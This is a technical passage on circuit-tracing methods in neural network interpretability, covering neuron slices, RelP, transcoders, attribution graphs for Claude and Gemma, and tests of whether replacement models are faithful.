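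In the five-unit network, the averages over the four possible inputs are 1.25 for y, 0.25 for D and 0.5 for each of the other units. At x1 = x2 = 1, y is 2.75 above its average, D is 0.75 above and E is 0.5 above. If y starts with a credit of 1, D's contribution is 2.75 × 3 × 0.75, or about 6.2, and E's is about 1.4. Dropping E would change y by 0.5 out of 4, or 12.5%, so a threshold of 20% removes it. A and C both stay because dropping even the smaller of the two would change D's total by half, so the slice is A, C and D.

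Because the baseline is an average, a neuron gets no credit for activity it has on every image, but the slice depends on the data used for profiling. NNSlicer was also slow, taking about 39 seconds per image on ResNet10, a ten-layer image network, and 553 seconds on the larger ResNet18. Processing images in batches reduced these times to 3.4 and 45 seconds per image.

Zhang and colleagues used slices to detect adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. They trained a second classifier on normal images to predict the network's label from the slice, then flagged any image for which the two labels disagreed. On average over a range of attacks, this caught all the adversarial images, and 83% of the flagged images were adversarial. They also cut the network down to the slice for a few chosen classes, and this smaller network was more than 80% accurate without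 retraining. So the slices contain useful information about the network's decisions, but neither test shows that the network normally uses only the slice to decide.

### Paths the network did not use

A different method finds what its inventors called critical data routing paths by training gates. It multiplies each neuron's activation by an adjustable number, the gate, and for a single input it minimises

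difference between the full and gated outputs + γ × (sum of all gates)

The gates cannot be negative, and γ sets how strongly the method favours small paths. In VGG-16, a large image classifier, the method could remove about 87% of the network without changing the prediction. It has the same aim as the learned masks for edges in language models, but it trains new gates for every input and replaces activity with zero.

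In 2021, Khakzar and colleagues showed that a path can preserve a network's output when other neurons are removed, even if the network did not originally use that path. This can happen because removing one neuron can switch on another that was at zero. Suppose y = A + F, where F = ReLU(1 − A). When A is 1, F is 0 and all of y comes from A. Setting A to zero raises F to 1, so y stays at 1. The path through F is as small as possible and reproduces the output, even though F contributed nothing to it in the original run.

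To test how far this could go, they designed a pruning method that looks for such paths. At each step, it removed the least important neuron that was still active, which could allow neurons that had been at zero to switch on. When they ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 images and kept 10% of the neurons, about 69% of the kept neurons had been at zero in the original run.

For the learned gates, the result depended on their starting values. When all gates started at 1, as in the original method, about 8% of the selected neurons had originally been at zero. Random starting values led to paths much further from the originally active neurons. When Khakzar and colleagues generated images to maximise the output of these paths, the images looked like noise, whereas gates that started at 1 still gave recognisable parts of the original image. The original method therefore worked partly because of a starting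 value that its inventors had not discussed, since the training objective alone would have accepted much worse paths. Drori's 2026 results with pruned language models show that the problem persists.

Khakzar and colleagues proposed choosing neurons by their contribution instead. One version multiplies a neuron's activation by the gradient of the output, and another averages the gradient as the activation rises from zero. Both give a neuron at zero a score of zero, which excludes it from the path. This is reasonable if zero is the right point of comparison. But when only x2 is on, y is 0 instead of 3 because D is at zero, so a researcher asking why the output differs from that of another input would want D in the answer.

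### Relevance in place of gradients

RelP, short for relevance patching, combines relevance propagation with attribution patching, the gradient estimate behind EAP. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues keep the formula but replace the gradient:

score(n) = (n_counterfactual − n_original) · ρ_n

Here n_original and n_counterfactual are unit n's activity on the two inputs, and ρ_n is the factor that relevance propagation multiplies the unit's activity by to get its relevance. RelP needs the same three passes as attribution patching.

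The methods differ in what the backward pass treats as constant. GPT-2's neurons use GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. GELU(x) is x multiplied by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. At x = −1, the output is about −0.16 and the gradient is about −0.08, so the gradient predicts that raising x to 0 will lower the output by 0.08, but the output rises by 0.16. RelP holds Φ(x) constant at 0.16, its value at x = −1, and predicts the rise exactly. The prediction is exact because the new input is 0, and for other changes it is an approximation.

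Rescaling the residual stream causes a bigger problem for gradients. Doubling the entire stream leaves the rescaled version almost unchanged, so the products of each entry and its gradient add up to nearly zero. The stream therefore gets almost no credit, even though the output depends entirely on it. RelP avoids this problem by holding the scale constant.

Many newer models also multiply two signals that both depend on the input. If the signals are 2 and 3, multiplying each by its gradient credits each with the full product of 6, for a total of 12. The half rule halves the credit, so each gets 3.

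RelP does not fix every error of attribution patching. With ReLU, the factor it holds constant is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, the same as ReLU's gradient. In the five-unit network, RelP would still predict that removing A lowers y by 6, when y falls by 3.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with real patching on 100 pairs of the Mary-and-John sentences, swapping the two names in each counterfactual. The table shows how well each method's scores correlate with the patching results for four of their eight models. Each cell lists attribution patching first, then RelP. A correlation of 1 means that a method's scores match the patching results exactly, apart from a constant shift and a positive scaling factor.

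| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons across eight models. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 small, where both did well. But in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, RelP's best correlation was 0.62, so its scores account for less than 40% of the variation in the real effects. The experiments covered only one task, and the researcher has to choose suitable rules for each type of model.

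In a second test, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues looked for circuits of learned features for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, which needed ten steps for each estimate. They also mention another attribution method that takes little compute to find circuits, the information flow routes that Javier Ferrando and Elena Voita proposed in 2024.

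### Circuits of neurons in Llama

Arora and colleagues developed essentially the same method at about the same time and applied it to single MLP neurons. They first studied subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using four kinds of sentence. Some had a phrase or clause between the subject and the verb. For each kind, they scored every neuron on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. They kept the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit and tested it on 40 new pairs, setting all other neurons to their average values.

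About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb. A circuit of about 200 was almost perfectly faithful, and ablating it alone removed nearly all of the behaviour. When Arora and colleagues used integrated gradients, they needed more neurons than learned features to do equally well. With RelP they needed about the same number of each, even though RelP used one backward pass and integrated gradients used ten. So the scoring method was part of the reason neurons had earlier seemed to be poor units.

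Counterfactual sentences are easy to write for verb agreement but not for most other language model behaviors. Arora and colleagues therefore repeated the test with zero as the baseline, making each neuron's score its activation multiplied by its coefficient. RelP again needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients.

A circuit also needs edges. For a source neuron s and a target neuron t, they computed

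flow(s→t) = (contribution of s to t / activation of t) × score of t

In the five-unit network at x1 = x2 = 1, A contributes 2 to D, D's activation is 1 and its score is 3, so the flow from A to D is 6. Credit can also travel from s to t through neurons in the layers between them. Blocking those routes in the backward pass leaves only the direct effect, and doing so gave the best circuits. Even those circuits needed about 100,000 edges among 1,000 candidate neurons to exceed 80% faithfulness. That is too many edges to inspect one at a time, though a list of 200 neurons may be short enough to study.

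They then looked for separate steps of reasoning in a version of the same model trained to follow instructions. They wrote 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They used the sum of the five highest logits as the metric and kept each neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of that sum, except for 12 they excluded by hand.

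The Dallas question gave 257 neurons. Automatically written descriptions of what each neuron responds to were already available, and Arora and colleagues used these to pick out 23 with especially clear meanings. The 23 fell into six groups:

| Group | Examples of what its neurons respond to |
|---|---|
| Capital | The word "capital" in English or in several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | The word "state"; statehood |
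| Dallas | Places in Texas, including Houston |
| Texas | Texas |
| Say a capital | Contexts in which the name of a capital comes next |
| Say Austin | Words ending in "un", among others |

Lindsey and colleagues had found the same six categories in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using learned features instead of neurons. To test each group, Arora and colleagues multiplied its activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling each group except "State" changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states.

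Changing the activation of one neuron in the "Say a capital" group was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This is good evidence that the model takes the step from state to capital separately from the step before it. The six-group diagram is weaker evidence about the complete computation. It leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons, and Arora and colleagues chose the other 23 partly because their descriptions made sense. They also chose a separate factor for each group, so the tests show that the groups can change the answer but not how much each contributes in a normal run.

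### A circuit that changes during training

A traced circuit is specific to one set of weights, and further training may change it. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed subject–verb agreement through the training of Pythia-1B and ten copies of the smaller Pythia-410M that started from different random weights. They used pairs of sentence openings such as "The key to the cabinet", which takes "is", and "The keys to the cabinet", which takes "are". A model passed a pair only if it gave the right verb a higher probability than the wrong one in both.

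At step 512 of 143,000, every model passed less than 2% of the pairs. By step 2,000, the median for the smaller models was 96.9%. It was 91.7% at the end of training, so almost all the learning took place in the first 2% of training.

Yao and colleagues ranked neurons with RelP, then tested them with interventions. Let G be the average log probability of the right verb minus that of the other verb, and let G′ be the value for the same two verbs after the sentence with the opposite subject. They computed

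necessity = (G − G with the units at their averages) / G

sufficiency = (G − G with the units' activity from the other sentence) / (G − G′)

A sufficiency of 1 means swapping these units has the same effect as swapping the noun. Sufficiency differs from faithfulness because the rest of the network keeps working normally.

For each checkpoint, they estimated the smallest number of top-ranked neurons at the subject noun that scored at least 50% on both tests. In most models the number fell early in training, while accuracy hardly changed, and levelled off about halfway through. The decline was uneven. In Pythia-1B the number was 42 at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. But 20 of the 21 neurons from step 18,000 were among the 41, so the core of the circuit persisted. In two of the smaller models the number rose sharply late in training, when their training loss also suddenly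 increased.

The attention heads changed more. A few heads carry the subject's grammatical number from the noun to the end of the phrase. In Pythia-1B, two heads in layer 15 did this at first, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important. No model had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training.

Yao and colleagues tested which head each neuron worked through by changing the neuron's activity twice, first normally and then with a head's value input held fixed. If the effect disappeared the second time, it had passed through that head. Many neurons that worked through the main layer-15 head early in training later worked through the layer-13 head. A researcher who traced the circuit at step 2,000 would have found a real mechanism, but not the main one in the finished model.

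For the final Pythia-1B, they reduced the circuit to 18 neurons and the one head in layer 13. Ten neurons at the subject strengthen the signal that it is plural, the head moves this signal, and eight neurons at the end of the phrase affect the choice of verb, some of them by working against the correct one. Replacing the whole circuit's activations with their averages lowered G from 3.48 to 0.76, a necessity of 78%. Replacing them with activations from the other sentence lowered G to −2.29. Swapping the noun itself gives −3.48, so the circuit's sufficiency is 83%. Using all the MLP neurons in the same layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many, raised necessity only to 83% and sufficiency to 88%.

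They built this circuit without a fixed procedure, adding a few neurons found by another method to those that RelP had ranked highly, then removing three of the 21 candidates because these made little difference. They also left out the first MLP block, since ablating it damages the model generally. They say that one of the earlier heads still carries some of the signal. Even so, the circuit worked on sentences they had not used to find it, with 73% necessity and 82% sufficiency on 80 examples from Wikipedia, but it failed on sentences with an added adverb.

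## How attribution graphs are built from sparse features

Even a circuit of 18 neurons is hard to explain if the neurons are polysemantic, so many researchers trace circuits between learned features instead. Features are usually easier to label, but they are not parts of the original network, and it has no weights that directly connect them. Before tracing a circuit, researchers have to rewrite the network's computation in terms of features.

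### Circuits of autoencoder features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, did this for Pythia-70M. They trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream of every layer. An autoencoder rewrites an activation x as

x = Σ_i f_i v_i + b + ε

Here v_i is the direction of feature i, f_i is its activation (zero for most features), b is a constant, and ε is the error, the part of x that the features don't reproduce. The errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in x. Marks and colleagues kept each error as a separate unit, so the parts still added up to the original activation.

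Marks and colleagues scored features and error terms with integrated gradients, kept those above a threshold, and then did the same for the edges between them. On subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 units explained most of the model's behaviour, while explaining half of it with neurons took about 1,500 under the same procedure. This comparison is biased towards features, because each error term counts as one unit but is a whole vector that can carry anything the features missed. The model's performance dropped severely when they removed the error terms from the residual stream. Arora and colleagues' later results with neurons suggest that part of the gap also came from the scoring method and the choice of neuron activations.

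Marks and colleagues also used the features to improve a classifier that distinguished professors from nurses. It had been trained on data in which gender matched profession perfectly. They ablated the features that a person judged irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, this raised accuracy for the group the classifier handled worst from 24.4% to 76.0%, and retraining raised it to 89.0%.

Autoencoders are limited for tracing circuits because they describe activity at one place in the network, not the computation between two places. A feature before an MLP block affects a feature after it through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. A researcher can measure this effect on one input, but it may differ on another.

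### Transcoders

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that, in one particular sentence, activates a later feature. Patching on that sentence does not show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do.

They avoided the problem by replacing the MLP block with a transcoder, which computes

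z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

output = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the block's input and z lists the activations of the features, which usually far outnumber the dimensions of x. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of W_enc), which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector (a column of W_dec), which it adds to the residual stream. Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − output‖² + λ Σ_i z_i

The first term makes the transcoder imitate the block, and the second keeps most features at zero.

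The features now take the place of the neurons, so the only nonlinear function between an earlier feature and a later one is the later feature's own ReLU. If both are at the same position, feature i directly contributes to the input of feature j

z_i × (decoder vector of i · encoder vector of j)

The dot product is a virtual weight, like those Elhage and colleagues calculated between neurons. It is the same for every input, and only z_i varies. For a contribution that passes through an attention head, Dunefsky and colleagues insert the head's OV matrix between the two vectors and multiply by the attention weight. They trace a circuit by finding the largest contributions to a chosen feature, then the largest contributions to each of those, and so on back to the tokens.

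The virtual weights can show what a feature responds to before anyone looks at example sentences. For one feature in GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues took the dot product of its encoder vector with the starting vector of every token. The highest scores included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so the feature probably responds to Polish surnames.

"Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits" tests whether transcoder features are harder to interpret than autoencoder features. The researchers examined 50 of each from Pythia-410M without knowing which were which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features.

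### The cross-layer transcoder

In *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues built Anthropic's version of the method on a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With a separate transcoder for each layer, similar features often activate one another in a long chain. For example, on the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one path had seven steps and consisted entirely of Copenhagen features. A single cross-layer feature can replace such a chain. In one comparison, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones.

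Let x^ℓ be the residual stream that the MLP block in layer ℓ reads and y^ℓ the block's output. The activations of the features in that layer are

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise turns it into zero. The transcoder's estimate of y^ℓ adds up what features in this layer and all earlier layers write to it:

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a^k

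Training minimises

Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ · a_i^ℓ)

In the second sum, W_dec,i^ℓ is all of feature i's decoder vectors joined together, and λ and c are constants. The function tanh levels off at 1, so making an active feature more active soon adds almost nothing to the penalty. The penalty therefore mainly limits how many features are active.

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for a small 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The next table describes the largest transcoder for each model. The error is a normalised measure of how far the transcoder's estimates are from the real MLP outputs.

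| Model | Features | Average active per token | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

### From the replacement model to one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues first ran the model with every MLP output replaced by the transcoder's estimate. In this replacement model, features read from the residual stream after earlier features have altered it, so errors can build up from layer to layer. For the 18-layer model, the replacement matched the original's most likely next token on about 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average, because the researchers kept only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

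A replacement that gives a different token half the time is a poor guide to any particular answer. They therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt and make three changes to the replacement:

1. Every attention head keeps the attention weights it had in the original run.
2. The factors that rescale the residual stream also keep their original values.
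3. At each layer and position, they add the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's estimate, as a constant.

These changes make every activation and logit match the original model's on that prompt. Because the changes guarantee this match, it does not show that the two models reach the answer in the same way. But the local model is much easier to trace, because the only nonlinear functions left are the features' thresholds. Each feature's input, before the threshold is applied, is a sum of separate contributions.

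### Edges from a backward pass

The attribution graph displays these contributions. Its points, or nodes, are the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the errors, and the most likely output tokens. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the virtual weight between the two in the local replacement model. In full, the virtual weight is

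w(s→t) = Σ_ℓ (d_s^ℓ)ᵀ J^ℓ e_t

Here d_s^ℓ is the decoder vector with which s writes to layer ℓ, e_t is the encoder vector of t, and the sum covers the layers from s up to t. The matrix J^ℓ adds up every route from where s writes to where t reads, either directly along the residual stream or through the OV matrices of attention heads.

A backward pass avoids calculating J^ℓ route by route, which would take far too long. Ameisen and colleagues start with e_t at the target's layer and position and pass it back through the original model, treating MLP outputs, attention weights and rescaling factors as constants. This produces a vector at every earlier layer and position. A source's contribution is its activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder vector with that vector. One backward pass gives all the edges into one target, so the total computation grows in proportion to the number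 of active features.

The five-unit network can serve as its own replacement model if we treat its units as features. At x1 = x2 = 1, the edge from A to D weighs 1 × 2 = 2 and the edge from C to D weighs 1. These add up to 3, and D's bias of −2 reduces its input to 1. The edge from B to E also weighs 1. The edge from D to y weighs 3, and the edge from E to y weighs 1.

### Pruning

Around a hundred features may be active at each token, so even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge weight and scale the weights so that the edges into each node add up to 1. If N is the matrix of scaled weights, the influence of every node on every other is

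N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. N covers direct edges, N² covers paths of two edges, and so on. They rank nodes by their influence on the output tokens and keep the highest-ranked ones that together hold about 80% of the total influence. They then keep the edges that hold about 98% of what remains.

In the five-unit network, D supplies 3/4 of the input to y and E supplies 1/4. Ignoring the bias, A supplies 2/3 of D's input, so its influence on y is 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. C's influence is 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, and B's, which acts through E, is also 1/4. The five influences add up to 2. If we keep at most 80% of this total, we keep D, A and only one of B, C and E, which have equal scores. But removing C would lower y by 3, while removing B or E would lower it by only 1. The ranking helps make a graph readable, but it does not predict the effect of removing each node.

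Pruning usually removes about nine tenths of the nodes, cuts the number of edges by a factor of about 500, and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%. Ameisen and colleagues measure the remaining graph with a completeness score, the share of the important nodes' inputs that the graph accounts for. They count errors and pruned nodes as unexplained. The table shows the trade-off for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG".

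| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

### Grouping and steering

Even after pruning, the graph for a longer prompt can have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers therefore group features that play the same role on that prompt into supernodes. They do this by hand, because none of the automatic clustering methods that Ameisen and colleagues tried could produce all the groupings they needed. The groupings are partly subjective and can hide differences between the features in a group.

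Researchers then test the graph by steering: they change the features' activations in the original model and measure the effect on other features and on the output. Steering a cross-layer feature takes care because the feature writes to many layers. If a researcher adds the change at every layer during a run, the change at layer 2 may alter the output of layer 3, so the feature's effect there is counted twice. Ameisen and colleagues instead compute the changed MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance, hold them fixed, and let only the later layers recompute. They keep the attention weights at their original values.

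This makes some of the tests too easy. If A has a direct edge to B, changing A almost has to change B, because both the graph and the test use the same decoder and encoder vectors. It is more informative to test whether the change then travels from B to C and on to the output, as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues often have to reverse the sign of a group's activations, because setting them to zero changes too little. They suspect that each intervention captures only part of the real mechanism.

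### Writing an acronym

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it correctly continued with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model could not have memorised its acronym.

The graph has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Three features are active on "Digital" and respond to the word in different cases and contexts. These differences don't matter here because the word always starts with D, so the researchers put the three features in one supernode. Each word's features activate others that promote its first letter in the right place in the acronym. For example, "say D_" promotes tokens that begin with D, and "say _A" promotes tokens with A second. These lead to "say DA_" and "say DAG", which raise the logit of "DAG". Other features indicate that the text is inside an acronym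 and that the acronym has already begun with N.

When the researchers reversed the activations of one word's features, the features for that word's first letter became less active. The "say DA_" group became less active whether they reversed "Digital" or "Analytics", as expected if it combines the two. Reversing "say _A" had only a minor effect on the output, partly because that group contains one feature while "say D_" contains six. Multiplying the "say _A" feature's activation by −5 instead of −1 had a larger effect.

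The word "National" hardly influences the output in this graph, even though the correct output depends on the N already being there. Ameisen and colleagues guess that "National" mainly affects where the attention heads attend, an effect the graph leaves out.

### Recalling a fact in two steps

The best-known attribution graph shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could identify Texas and then its capital, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both. In their graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate a "say a capital" group. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups then both activate "say Austin". A shortcut that does not depend on identifying the state also contributes. Arora and colleagues later put a version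 of the same question to Llama.

The researchers labelled and grouped the features before testing them. Suppressing the "Dallas" group made the "Texas" and "say Austin" groups less active but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" group made "say a capital" and "say Austin" less active but hardly changed "Texas". Suppressing the "say a capital" group made the model give completions that weren't capitals.

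The strongest test replaced the intermediate step, "Texas", with "California". Lindsey and colleagues graphed the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find the "California" features. In the Dallas prompt, they then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento", California's capital, although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not produce that answer, so the model can use its representation of the state to find the capital. Similar swaps with places that are not US states sometimes needed much stronger activations, and the researchers suggest that these features fit less naturally into this circuit.

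Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are the successes, so they show what can happen inside the model but not how often.

### Explaining where attention goes

Holding the attention weights fixed makes tracing simpler, but for some prompts it leaves out the most interesting step, which is how the model chooses where to attend. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Elhage and colleagues explained this kind of repetition in 2021 from the weights of a two-layer model.

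In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part. They split each head's attention score, which comes from its QK circuit, into contributions from pairs of features. If features describe the stream at both the query and the key position, the score before the softmax is the sum of

a_i × b_j × (v_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K v_j)

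over every pair of a query feature i and a key feature j, plus terms for biases and errors. Here a_i and b_j are the features' activations, and v_i and v_j are their directions. Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions. With 100 active features at each position, a single head has 10,000 pairs, so researchers rank them by size and look at the largest.

They also need to know which heads carry each edge. Between distant layers this is hard to calculate, because a signal can pass through a different head, or none, in every layer. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 heads per layer, a signal that crosses five layers can take 13⁵ = 371,293 routes, even if we ignore stops at other positions. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. The share of an edge from source s to target t that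 head h carries is then

a_s × a_t × (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) × attention_h

where O_h and V_h are the head's output and value matrices and attention_h is its attention weight between the two positions. The cost of this choice is that edges through MLP blocks are no longer linear, so they may apply only to the prompt in question. Kamath and colleagues had also tried sparse features for the attention layers themselves, but the errors built up across layers until they dominated the graph.

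The researchers found two steps for the Aunt Sally prompt. At the first "Sally", heads attend to the word before it because a query feature for first names matches a key feature for titles that come before names. This marks "Sally" as an aunt's name. At the last "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features in the keys of 3% to 10% of the model's heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common aunt names.

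In another example, the model is asked whether a banana is yellow. Some attention heads attend to "banana" more strongly when the stated colour fits, and others when it doesn't. The researchers had expected the model to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. When they suppressed a "yellow" feature and activated a "red" one in these heads' queries alone, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to distinguish right from wrong answers to a simple addition problem.

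QK attributions explain a head's score for one position but not how it compares with the scores for other positions. Researchers still have to find out by hand when a head attends to a word mainly because the other words scored badly. Kamath and colleagues also cite earlier work that trained autoencoders to make the interactions between query and key features sparse, so that there are fewer pairs to read. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) present an open library that still holds attention weights fixed, and they list attributions for attention as a next step.

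### Open tools and the cost of training

Researchers outside Anthropic can now make attribution graphs for open models. The library Circuit-Tracer computes and prunes graphs and runs interventions, and the website Neuronpedia lets people explore the features and graphs. Training the transcoder still takes the most computation, because each feature needs a decoder vector for every layer it writes to. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 graphics processor, and training one with 5 million features for the 9B version would take about 3,800 hours.

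CLT-Forge is meant to make this training practical for academic groups. Draye and colleagues used it to train a transcoder with 65,536 features in each of the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. Compression reduced the storage needed for the model's activations during training from about 20 terabytes to about 4. The library divides the features among processors because the whole transcoder soon becomes too large for one.

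### Models that take or make images

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, applied the method to Gemma-3-4B, which answers questions about images. They trained a transcoder for each layer on both text and images. Gemma lets image tokens attend to one another in both directions, so the graphs also needed edges from later image tokens to earlier ones. Labelling the features was harder than for text, because an image token has no word attached to it. Yang and colleagues mapped the image regions that the vision encoder had attended to for each token, but these maps sometimes showed nothing relevant.

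In one test, the model completed "This is the planet" next to a picture of Mars. When the researchers suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those they had found with a picture of Earth, the answer changed to Earth. They ran their interventions on a version of Gemma with transcoders in place of its MLP blocks, so this is weaker evidence about Gemma itself than a test on the original model. Building a simple graph took 20 minutes on one H100, and collecting examples to interpret about 1,000 features took 20 hours.

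Diffusion models needed more changes. They generate an image by removing noise over several steps, using the same network each time. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) studied FLUX.1 [schnell], which uses four steps and handles text and image in separate streams in its first 19 blocks. They trained transcoders for each stream in the first 16 blocks and gave each transcoder the current step as an extra input. Without this input, the text transcoders had twice the error or needed several times as many active features. An image model also has no single output token to trace back from, so each graph explains one feature at one position and step. Mazur et al. then added up each feature's contributions over all positions, which made the graph about a tenth of the size but can hide contributions that cancel out.

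Across 20 targets, the text stream's share of attribution fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last. Consistent with this, suppressing the text features for a cat in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, while suppressing them in the last two steps never removed it.

Mazur and colleagues also tested whether attribution graphs are better than activity alone for choosing which features to change. FLUX tends to draw objects in their usual colour, so a prompt for a white stop sign often gives a red one. They suppressed a feature for red and three other features, chosen either from the red feature's attribution graph or because they were often active at the same time as it. An annotator judged the images without knowing which method had produced them.

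| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Red feature and three chosen by co-activation | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Red feature and three chosen from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The difference in colour between the last two rows was not statistically significant. The graph's advantage was that its features destroyed the object less often, though for "a blue strawberry on a white plate" they destroyed it in all 30 images.

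## Whether an attribution graph describes the original model

An attribution graph describes a local replacement model. This model matches the original on the prompt it was built for because researchers add the transcoder's errors back as constants, so it would match even if the transcoder worked in a completely different way from the original.

Suppose someone replaced the five-unit network with y = 2E. At x1 = x2 = 1 this gives 2 instead of 4, so adding an error term of 2 makes the outputs equal. A graph of this replacement would contain E and the unexplained error, but neither D nor x2. Switching x2 off shows the mistake, because the original output falls to 1 while the replacement's stays at 4.

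A transcoder with no error on a given set of inputs can still misrepresent how the original model computes its output. For example, let F = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). Then y = 3F + E matches the original whenever both inputs are 0 or 1, although F does in one step what A, C and D do in two. The outputs differ only on other inputs, such as x1 = 2 and x2 = 0, where the original gives 8 and the replacement gives 5.

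Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how closely the replacement model's responses to changes match the original model's. This differs from the faithfulness of a circuit.

### Making the same change in both models

In their broadest test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change at one token position in the 18-layer model and in its local replacement, then compared the effects in later layers. They held attention weights fixed in both models. They added either a random direction or a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream, or they altered an earlier feature. They consider altering an earlier feature the most realistic test, since a random direction may hardly matter to the model.

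One layer after the change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two effects of equal size with a cosine similarity of 0.8 would have an error of 0.4, so the replacement seems to get the size of the effect roughly right at this distance.

The discrepancies then grew from layer to layer. The direction of the effect drifted gradually, but its size could become badly wrong, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the rescaling of the residual stream is responsible, because the original model recomputes its rescaling factors after a change, while the local replacement model keeps the old ones.

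Tests on individual features were more encouraging. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much each later feature changed. The graphs' influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured changes. The scores also predicted the effect of ablating a feature on the model's output better than the feature's activation or its direct edge to the output did.

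Researchers use a more lenient standard in the published case studies. They usually change a whole group of features, try the change at several layers and report the layer with the largest effect. This can confirm that one group excites another, but it doesn't test how strongly each feature affects every other, which a graph also implies. Ameisen and colleagues say they can predict the effects of a change reasonably well a few layers later but much worse many layers later, so long chains in a graph need more testing than short ones.

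### Influence that starts at an error

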